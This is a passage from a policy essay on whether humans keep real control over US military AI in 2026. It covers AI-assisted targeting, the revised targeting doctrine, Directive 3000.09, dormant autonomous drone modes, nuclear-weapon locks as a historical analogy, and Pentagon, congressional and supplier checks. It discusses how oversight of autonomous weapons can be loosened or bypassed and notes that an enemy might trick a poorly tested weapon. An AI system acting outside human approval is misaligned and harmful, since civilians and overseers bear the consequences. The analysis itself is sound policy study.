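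Pentagon leaders say that people made the decisions. Cooper said on 11 March that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, while AI turns hours or days of work into seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported.

No public evidence contradicts the claim that a person approved each strike, but the claim does not establish how much that person could see and check. The law does not settle that question either. CNN notes that it makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but places no explicit limit on where they can use AI in the process leading up to a strike.

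### The school in Minab

During the war a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, reportedly killing about 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's explainer, links the strike to reports that the campaign used AI recommendations. That link is a good reason to examine the software, but it does not show that the software proposed the school or that an officer working without it would have noticed the mistake.

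Different failures could lead to such a strike. An old database might still list the building as part of a military site, software might misread a recent image, or the missile might have been aimed at something else. If the database was wrong, even a reviewer with plenty of time could check the nominated target against the same outdated record and approve it.

An inquiry could distinguish these failures by publishing when the building was added to the target list, who last confirmed what it was used for, and what the approving officer had on screen. Minab was clearly a disaster, but without those facts it is weak evidence about AI.

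On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but does not write legislation, took testimony on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Oliverio. She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognize a bad recommendation in time to stop it. Her argument is about the conditions for control in general, so it can't show what the officers responsible for a particular strike in Iran knew. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still listing in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

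### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, its doctrine on how staffs choose and deal with targets. Only the 2018 edition is public. Bloomberg reported the change on 25 June, based on internal documents it had seen, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes that report. Current procedures assume that a human operator starts every action, whereas the new text envisages AI starting some steps while a person supervises.

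Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine's phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger, but the phrase alone doesn't support that conclusion. The actions could be targeting tasks short of an attack, such as sending a drone back for another look or starting an estimate of civilian casualties. Software could save time by starting those tasks without deciding to strike anything. If it started the strike itself, the human supervisor would become a person on the loop. Outsiders would need the full text to know which actions the doctrine covers.

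A defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. The official was describing tools now in use, while the disputed passage concerns systems the military might adopt, so both accounts could be accurate. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from past operations. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" but contains no ethical guidelines.

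Commanders must normally follow joint doctrine, but it binds them less tightly than a treaty because they may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. Doctrine's greater influence is on training. In 1941 the Navy had no crews trained for unrestricted warfare. A targeting staff that had spent years practising how to monitor AI-initiated actions could adapt much faster if the Pentagon later allowed those actions to include attacks.

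### Weapons limited only by policy

Just Security observes that some weapons can already operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. Anduril's Altius is an example, if its operators do make the final decision on each engagement. Early versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, were more limited. Operators flew them for most of the mission, but they could keep pursuing a selected target if the radio link failed. Just Security also found no reports that the US military has authorized offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no direct Pentagon statement that it is not using them.

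A service can lift this kind of limit without changing the machine. Suppose the brigade's eight drones could find and attack a rocket launcher unaided, but they wait for the fires officer's approval. If the crews keep the drones in this mode only because of an order, a brigade under fire could ignore the order within minutes. If attacking without approval requires a software release signed in Washington, the brigade must first persuade someone who is not under fire. A hurried change of policy is least likely to affect a drone that has no software for recognizing launchers, but that drone is also less useful.

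Directive 3000.09 partly addresses the problem. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but that exemption should not normally cover a drone with a dormant autonomous mode. Officials might still disagree over whether an unused capability counts as a mode, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent need, which is easiest to justify during a war.

Human Rights Watch (2026) says a January AI memo from the Pentagon appears to remove the requirement for appropriate human judgment. In June, the White House ordered an update to the 2023 directive, which suggests that the directive was still in force. But the dispute shows that outsiders can struggle to tell whether a policy limit still exists.

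A dormant mode may also be badly tested. If policy forbids autonomous attacks in peacetime, crews have little reason to train for them, and testers may concentrate on the mode that units use. The first realistic test could then come in combat, as it did for the Navy's torpedo detonator. A service could send a faulty permission to every drone overnight, so the fault would spread faster than a faulty torpedo did.

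Congress could make the limit harder to lift by putting it into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that emphasize human judgment while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary could not waive a statutory limit alone unless Congress wrote in a waiver. But a ratified treaty is also supreme law under the Constitution, and Article 22 did not stop Stark from ordering unrestricted submarine warfare in 1941.

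### Why armies held back from gas

The ban on gas warfare is the best-known example of a limit that lasted. Armies had used gas widely in the First World War, and the main powers held large stocks in the Second. Yet they almost entirely avoided using it in battle in Europe, or in the fighting between Japan and the Western Allies. Germany did, however, murder prisoners with gas in its camps. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited gas in war, but neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it. The United States had, by contrast, ratified the submarine rules that it broke in 1941.

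Fear of retaliation explains much of this. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not use it in return. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military advisers to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate against Britain. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts suspected that the Allies had them too. Stark had less to fear, since Japan could do far less damage to American trade than American submarines could do to Japan's. Japan had already sunk an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the Pearl Harbor attack, although Washington probably did not know.

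Fear of retaliation only partly explains why the United States did not use gas in the Second World War. By the spring of 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, and General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas against Japanese troops who were holding out, but the United States still did not use it. President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the country would not use gas first. Many officers also disliked gas because it depended on the weather and could slow their own advance. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), which compares gas, submarines and the bombing of cities, finds that military culture explains restraint better than the treaties do.

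The table compares both historical limits with a rule that a person must approve each AI-assisted strike.

| | Merchant ships in 1941 | Gas | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the limit | Large, against an economy that lived on imports | Doubtful | Large in missile defence, small in most planned strikes |
| Visibility of a breach | High, once ships began to sink | High | Low, because an attack may look the same either way |
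| Fear of retaliation | Low | High between the main powers | Probably low |
| Officers' preferences | Many submariners wanted to lift it | Few wanted to use gas | Divided |
| Who could lift it | Senior admirals, in practice | National leaders | Senior officials, or a unit that can change the setting |

A requirement for human approval is therefore more likely to hold in planned strikes than in fast engagements, where it more closely resembles the submarine rule. It is weaker in both cases because neither an enemy nor a legislator can easily tell when a drone is acting without its operator's approval.

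Beliefs about the enemy could also weaken the rule. Holwitt argues that German submarine warfare made the American version seem more permissible. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace humans, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. An American commander who believed this might feel justified in switching on an autonomous mode, even if the enemy had not fielded such weapons.

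### An easy test and a harder one

Epic Fury was probably an easy test of human approval, at least at the start, because the United States could choose when to strike and prepare its targets. If reviewers approved nominations without checking them even then, they would be unlikely to check them more carefully in a war that began with a surprise attack. The Pentagon could largely settle whether reviewers checked the nominations by giving investigators the approval records for the first day. Investigators could separate targets that staffs had prepared before the war from those that software proposed during it, then compare how long officers spent on each group, what evidence they opened and what mistakes later came to light.

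Those records would not show whether a policy limit on weapons can hold when a force is taking serious losses. To find out, investigators would need to examine a unit that was losing drones to jamming because it had not switched them to autonomous attack, although it could have. The drones' settings would show whether the unit kept waiting for approval, and for how long. The wording of Directive 3000.09 could not show this, just as the Navy's 1944 instructions could not show what its submarines were doing.

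## Whether civilian leaders restrain delegation: nuclear weapons and the orders of 2026

Naval officers lifted the submarine rules in 1941 with little involvement from civilians. American presidents tried to make it physically impossible for officers to make that kind of decision about nuclear weapons on their own. They first kept the bombs out of the armed services' custody, and later ordered coded locks for many of the weapons. This is the best American evidence that civilian leaders will hold back a military that wants more freedom. In 2026, however, a civilian defense secretary has been telling the services that their checks on AI take too long.

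### Always and never

Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons, describes an "always/never dilemma". Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order an attack and never to go off otherwise, but a measure that helps with one goal usually hurts the other.

Suppose a launch needs the agreement of two officers. In a crisis each can be reached 95 per cent of the time, and each would wrongly agree to launch in one false alarm out of 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in one false alarm in a million, but both can be reached only about 90 per cent of the time. If either officer can launch alone, at least one can be reached 99.75 per cent of the time, but the risk of a mistaken launch in each false alarm rises to about one in 500.

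Feaver distinguishes two responses to this. Under assertive control, civilians hold the means of using the weapon themselves or watch the military closely, which favours "never". Under delegative control, they give officers the weapons and some authority to use them, which favours "always". A president who fears a colonel's mistake has reason to keep control, while one who fears a surprise attack on Washington has reason to delegate.

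### From civilian custody to advance authorization

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put U.S. atomic bombs under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The country had about nine bombs that year, and the commission kept their nuclear cores separate from the other parts. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders asked President Harry Truman for custody of the bombs. They argued that crews needed practice handling them and that a transfer in an emergency would waste time. Truman refused. According to Defense Secretary James Forrestal's diary, he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

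Civilian custody ended as the arsenal grew. Truman let the Air Force take nine bombs to the Pacific in April 1951, during the Korean War. President Dwight Eisenhower then gave the services many more, partly so that a Soviet attack on a few depots could not destroy them all. From the late 1950s, engineers also sealed the core inside new bombs, so the commission could no longer hand over the casing and keep the core. By the time Eisenhower left office, the services held most of the stockpile.

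In the late 1950s Eisenhower also approved secret instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or his successor. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet move and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place.

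An order that lets a drone attack after losing its radio link works much like Eisenhower's instructions. In both cases, someone gives general permission in advance, and it takes effect when nobody can consult that person. But Eisenhower gave his authority to people, who could look at the circumstances and hold back, while a drone can hold back only in circumstances that its designers foresaw.

### Coded locks and the Navy's exception

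In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, worked on a lock that would keep a weapon from detonating until someone entered a code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks, known as permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands.

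Many officers disliked the locks because a lock might jam, or the code might not arrive after an attack on headquarters. The locks also implied that presidents did not fully trust the people holding the weapons.

A service could also accept a lock and defeat its purpose. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to all zeros so that the codes could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the locks gave presidents only nominal control, because launch crews already knew the code.

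The Navy kept comparable controls off its missile submarines until 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and the Navy argued that a missing code could disable the part of the arsenal most likely to survive an attack. It relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to act together. Since 1997, a crew has needed a combination from outside the submarine to open a safe containing a launch key.

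### Which AI agents resemble nuclear weapons

Truman's arrangement was manageable because there were few bombs. But the stockpile had reached about 25,000 when Kennedy introduced locks, so small numbers can't fully explain civilian control. Officials could still count and track every warhead, and each one contained a physical device that engineers could lock. Presidents also stayed interested because a single unauthorized detonation could destroy a city or start a war. Even so, it took decades to bring submarines under similar control.

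The table compares nuclear weapons with three kinds of military AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Automated missile defence | Small attack drones | Targeting and planning software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Thousands, each one tracked | Few enough to track | Potentially hundreds of thousands | A few programs with many users |
| Harm from one failure | A city, or a wider war | An aircraft and everyone aboard | Usually local | The same error in many units |
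| What a lock could block | Detonation | Automatic fire | Autonomous attack | Commands to weapons, but not bad advice |
| Presidential attention | Sustained | Occasional | Mostly to building more | Mostly to faster adoption |

Missile defence is the closest match to nuclear weapons, but it leaves so little time that an authorization code sent from far away would often arrive too late. Small drones would be far more numerous than nuclear weapons, since the Autonomous Warfare Command memo that Vincent obtained calls for cheap drones in bulk. If each flight had a one-in-10,000 chance of an unauthorized attack, 10,000 flights would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A president might accept that risk with drones, but would not with nuclear weapons.

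A coded lock on a drone's autonomous mode is technically plausible. The brigade's drones could require a permission from division that covers one area for a few hours. The Navy's old objection would apply, because a jammed drone can't receive a code. Division could load the permission before take-off, but the lock would then work like one of Eisenhower's advance authorizations. A lock also can't distinguish a rocket launcher from a lorry. It would help the division's commander decide when drones may attack alone, but it wouldn't give the fires officer any say over what they hit.

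Planning software is even harder to control, because its use involves no moment comparable to detonation. A commander who keeps the software disconnected from weapons can still follow its bad advice.

Legislators seem to find it easier to set clear limits on AI for nuclear weapons than for other weapons. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, the bill relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment", with some added design requirements, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

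### The January strategy

In Posen's theory, civilians push reluctant officers to change. In the history of nuclear custody, they also restrained officers who wanted more freedom. In 2026 civilian leaders have pushed much more than they have restrained. On 9 January, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), his name for the Pentagon. Under the heading "Speed Wins" he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

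Hegseth told the department to eliminate "blockers" in testing, evaluation and certification, as well as in contracting, hiring and data sharing. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. One of his seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

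The strategy also changes officers' incentives to be careful. The department will measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and will use data on the last two to decide future funding. Exercises that use little AI face budget reviews. A colonel who switches off an unreliable agent for a month could therefore make her unit's numbers look worse, unless the measure of mission impact accounts for the mistakes she avoided.

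The under secretary for research and engineering runs the Barrier Removal Board, which is responsible for clearing obstacles. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the same official must also help approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, which is one such obstacle. The directive is department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. However, the directive has its own waiver procedure, and there is no public evidence that the board has waived any of it.

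The strategy's six unclassified pages mention neither human judgment nor the directive, so it is hard to confirm Human Rights Watch's reading that the strategy removes the requirement for human judgment. But Hegseth also told his chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, which could remove the requirement without an open announcement.

### Memorandum 11 and Senator Gallego's objections

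President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, with yearly reviews after that.

The White House memorandum is more careful than Hegseth's strategy. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it orders common testing methods within 120 days. It also calls for an AI test range and for training in the limits of current models. However, it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A person watching an autonomous weapon, ready to stop it, would meet that standard, but so might a headquarters that fixed the software after a bad strike.

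The memorandum's section on accountability is narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders answer for obligations concerning free speech, privacy, surveillance and civil liberties, which don't settle who decides to kill someone on a foreign battlefield. The only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors disregard it.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) accepted that the directive could change but objected to a hurried revision that weakened testing or commanders' judgment. His most distinctive argument was that an enemy might trick a badly tested American weapon into killing civilians or allied troops, so that a country hosting American bases would withdraw permission for US forces to operate there. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone working on preventing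 civilian harm.

This military reason for caution should appeal to people who care mainly about winning, but it is a prediction, and Gallego cited no case of an enemy doing this. He wanted answers by 26 June. He had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the week after sending the letter.

A defense official assured NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited Directive 3000.09 for the position that an operator has always been in the loop. The directive's 2023 text does not require this. Hegseth told senators that AI is not making lethal decisions. That may well describe current practice, but neither his statement nor the official's binds a commander next year.

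Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role in the use of force into law. His confidence, like much of the optimistic view, rests on officers' interests, whereas Gallego worries about the civilians who give officers their orders.

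### The missing revision

The 90 days ended on 3 September. Just Security still treated the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public text, and nobody outside the government can be sure whether a replacement exists or what it contains.

The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it, though it published both earlier versions. Some of the new rules could be in a classified annex, which Trump ordered on the same timetable. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about changes to the directive, so some legislators may know more than the public.

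The Pentagon was already secretive about the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the review process to particular weapons. A revision could therefore change a great deal without altering the wording, if it cut the time for reviews from six months to two weeks.

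Outsiders have suggested ways to strengthen the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Depending on the wording, that could bring the brigade's planning agent under the weapons rules. Just Security calls for tighter definitions. It also notes that some projects could eventually become fully autonomous, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis.

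The annual review could help the policy keep up with the technology. Just over ten years passed between the first directive and the second, which is far too long. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy may be out of date within six months. But a rule that changes every year is harder to teach, and each review gives an impatient secretary another chance to loosen it.

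### The administration's case for speed

Many delays in fielding military software have little to do with human control. A staff that waits a year for permission to connect a program to a network gains no power to refuse a target, and may spend that year using a worse program. AI models have improved so quickly that a rule keeping forces on old versions would create errors. The memorandum also reasonably claims that AI can help make operations precise enough to spare civilians. Soldiers can also die if delay lets an enemy field better drones first.

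Hegseth's preference for frequent trials by troops is sensible as well. Users find faults that a committee would miss, and software makers can fix many of them in days. Elected leaders are also entitled to accept more risk than the previous administration did.

The 30-day target limits how thoroughly testers can check a model. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a particular dangerous error less than once in 1,000 cases, they need about 3,000 realistic trials without that error. That is 100 a day for 30 days, which is easy in a good simulation but very hard with real drones in mud and under jamming. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 1,000 trials a day. The strategy includes a project, Ender's Foundry, to speed up simulation. If its simulations match real combat conditions well enough, the schedule may be reasonable for software that gives advice.

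The case is much weaker when the department speeds up fielding and cuts the staff who look for faults, because an administration that wanted both speed and control would be hiring testers. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would reduce the testing office's funding by two-thirds. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the division that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

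### What officers may properly do

Eisenhower was a civilian president when he loosened nuclear control, and General Smith, the Marine commandant, wants Marines to use small drones without asking permission. The events of 2026 are therefore not a clean reversal, with reckless civilians facing cautious generals. There is little public evidence that senior officers are demanding more checks on AI than Hegseth wants. Some probably will, though, and the usual theories of civilian control have uncomfortable implications for them.

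Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilians as employers who choose how closely to monitor the military, and officers as employees who choose whether to do the job as asked. He calls it "shirking" when officers pursue their own preferences instead. In his view, elected civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer may know better than the secretary how a drone fails, but the officer should not decide how much risk the country should accept.

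By that standard, a general who quietly delays a targeting agent is shirking, even if the agent is bad. Strategic Air Command was shirking too, if it really set its launch codes to zeros. It is hard to condemn Strategic Air Command and admire the general simply because the general prefers more checks, although a delay in fielding a drone is much easier to correct than an unauthorized launch.

Officers can openly give frank advice, and members of the Joint Chiefs can by law submit advice that differs from their chairman's. Suppose a commander finds that her reviewers catch only half of the planted errors after a model update. She can report this, recommend waiting three weeks for retraining and ask for a written decision. If her superiors tell her to go ahead, they at least know about the problem. An open request for delay with a reason and an end date is a form of advice, unlike a delay disguised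 as a contracting problem.

An officer who insists on a test that a current rule requires, such as the realistic testing in the 2023 directive, is obeying the rule. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a serving officer, can also properly withhold his approval in the directive's senior reviews. If Hegseth lawfully removes those reviews, officers lose that power, but a commander can usually still set tighter limits for her own unit, such as keeping drones out of autonomous mode near a town.

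Officers must disobey clearly illegal orders, but refusal is reserved for extreme cases. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a subordinate who refuses takes the risk of being wrong. An order to use a poorly tested planning agent would probably be lawful, while an order to release drones that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians into a crowded town probably would not, because the law of war forbids attacks that can't be directed at a military target. Many disputes about AI will fall between these two cases, where an officer has serious doubts but no clear legal ground to refuse.

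Her position is worse because the department holds the human operator and the chain of command responsible for lawful use, according to the official who spoke to NOTUS. A fires officer could therefore have to answer for a strike made with software whose pace of adoption she did not choose. Some writers on military ethics think it is acceptable for senior officers in such a position to resign and explain why. Feaver has argued against resignation in protest, partly because it would lead civilians to choose generals for their loyalty.

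### Evidence to look for

The most important questions about the revised directive are whether it keeps the requirements for human judgment, realistic testing and the vice chairman's approval, and who can waive them. If the requirements survive and reviewers only have to meet deadlines, the administration has mostly targeted slow paperwork. If the Barrier Removal Board can waive them in a monthly meeting, civilian leaders have removed a check that their predecessors created in 2012.

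The board's decisions would be even better evidence, because they would show which barriers officials considered unnecessary. A hundred waivers of network paperwork would be more reassuring than ten waivers of tests on weapons that select their own targets. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Waivers of rules outside the directive might not be reported to Congress.

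A disagreement between a commander and the secretary would test the reversal. If Hegseth or Trump refused a commander's request to let drones attack on their own, civilians would be restraining delegation much as Truman did in 1948. It would be evidence of the reversal if a commander reported that her reviewers could no longer catch the software's mistakes and the secretary ordered her to keep up the pace.

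## Whether Congress, auditors and suppliers can act as a check

If a commander warns that her reviewers miss the software's mistakes and the secretary orders her to keep up the pace anyway, she has few lawful options left. Others might still step in. The Pentagon has its own AI officials, Congress has auditors and controls the budget, and the companies that build the models can refuse to supply them. How useful they are depends on whether they learn of the problem, whether they can stop the software, and how long that takes.

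### What the auditors found

The GAO's October 2026 study, which reported the 378 AI use cases, is mainly about "Responsible AI". This is the Pentagon's name for an approach that is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy and to speed up its adoption. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

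The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes guidance on Responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out with their own staff. A 2022 plan set out 64 "lines of effort", such as appointing someone in each component to lead on Responsible AI and producing tools for applying the department's ethical principles throughout a system's life. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still unfinished.

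A working council is supposed to help the components solve problems together, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what other components did. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet. Officials also thought they were unlikely to fill the Responsible AI division's seven empty posts during a reorganization.

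The answers about individual projects are harder to interpret. Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations. That may be a good sign, because finding risks requires looking for them, and the other four offices may not have looked very hard. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, six broad guidelines from 2021 on matters such as oversight and verification. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the guidelines came in a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction.

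Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. This is probably the most worrying answer, since a model can perform worse after an update or in unfamiliar terrain. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where a service is likely to do much of its targeting. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

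Ten projects are too few to show how common any of these problems are. The survey also ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth's AI strategy, so it describes the department before his push for speed. The audit took just over two years, which is reasonable for a study of how an organization works, but a faulty targeting model could be updated many times in that period.

The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI staffing and coordination, which were still open in May. The Pentagon agreed to the two new recommendations in an email but had implemented neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The GAO can't compel it to act, and neither change would by itself give anyone the power to halt a project.

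### The AI office's new superior

The central AI office replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it down a level, so that it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. This could help the office work with the people who develop new systems. But the under secretary, Emil Michael, also runs the Barrier Removal Board, which is responsible for clearing away delays. An AI official who wants more testing must now persuade him before the objection can reach the deputy secretary through normal channels.

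Michael's office doesn't have a full view of the services' work either. Another GAO study, reported by the Washington Times (2026) in February, found that the office could not certify the services' technology budgets because it received too little timely information to tell whether their spending matched the department's priorities. Finding out about a project often depended on "who you know", and the office estimated that it knew of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the services were developing in AI and three other expensive fields.

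The services opposed giving the office power over their budgets because they expected delays, more work and less independence. They were partly protecting their own authority, as services often do. But the proposed power would help the office match spending to strategy, and Michael could use it to speed up a weapon as easily as to question one. Giving senior officials better information improves oversight only if they want to look for faults.

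### What Congress can do

Money is Congress's strongest tool because a service needs it every year. The defence act for fiscal 2026 withheld half the funding for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a system that heavily emphasises strikes and targeting. To get the rest, the Pentagon had to report the Army's detailed spending plans and show with "high assurance" that the system was secure. Legislators could use the same method to demand human approval, which those conditions did not address. For example, they could withhold money for a targeting agent until the Army reported how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

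However, Congress often uses money to push the Pentagon to move faster. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology. It recommended about $92 billion above the administration's discretionary request for priorities that included drones. Withholding funds is also a weaker check on software that a service already has and can update cheaply than on a new purchase.

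Congress can also require reports, though even a careful one achieves little if nobody in Congress has time to read it. The number it required from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, or roughly 27 a week, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). The Pentagon now uses AI to help write them, and Michael says this has greatly reduced the time they take. That is sensible for a routine inventory but less so for a report on whether reviewers can catch a model's errors, because much of that report's value comes from making an official examine the problem.

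The Senate has the most influence over appointees before it confirms them. It votes on the under secretaries and would vote on the general or admiral chosen to lead Autonomous Warfare Command, so senators could ask nominees for a public promise about human approval. They can do much less to enforce that promise after confirmation. They can delay other nominations in protest, but when Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for months in 2023 over the Pentagon's abortion policy, the policy stayed in place.

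### Two proposals for a legal limit

A statute would be harder to remove than the Pentagon's own rules, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. Two texts from June 2026 show how far Congress might go.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law. Liang reports that it would also require a way for operators to stop a system or take manual control, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Investigators could use those records to find out why a weapon attacked the wrong vehicle. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems worked against an enemy who adapts, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. Liang mentions no provision in the bill for how the testing office, which faces a large budget cut,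 would find the staff.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a much stricter bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. The exceptions closely match the weapons that can now skip senior review under Directive 3000.09, such as supervised defences against sudden attacks on a crewed ship. The bill would therefore outlaw most weapons that the directive sends to senior officials for review. It would also outlaw a drone with a dormant autonomous mode, even if its crew always waited for approval.

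The two proposals differ on several other points.

| | Senate committee's text | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed after review, with design and testing rules | Banned, with exceptions mainly for defence |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI decision to launch or detonate | The same, and no AI selection of targets |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A named person or chain of people with the practical ability to stop the system |
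| Learning from failures | A database of failures and near misses | Suppliers report security breaches and dangerous model behaviour, and the Pentagon informs Congress |

Gillibrand's bill also covers software that recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. The brigade's planning agent would need written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior. The Pentagon would have to tell the armed services committees 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But this notice is required only for the first deployment of a category of AI. If the Pentagon had already reported one target-recommending agent, it could argue that a very different model doing the same job needed no new notice.

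The ban would also put the military at a disadvantage because it covers development. American engineers could not build many of the autonomous weapons an enemy might use, even to learn how to defeat them. The committee's text avoids this problem but leaves "appropriate" judgment open to interpretation. It is also more likely to pass, since the committee's Republican majority accepted wording that came largely from a Democratic bill.

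Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Gillibrand introduced her bill on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, which finished its own text eight days later. In July the House passed a separate defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update its directive but leaves it most of the details. In mid-October the Senate's defence bill still had only committee approval (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then produced a combined bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. That bill still had to pass both chambers, and the Senate committee's approval did not guarantee that it would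 include the committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the supplier of the Claude models, had already tried to set its own limit while Congress was still debating one. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

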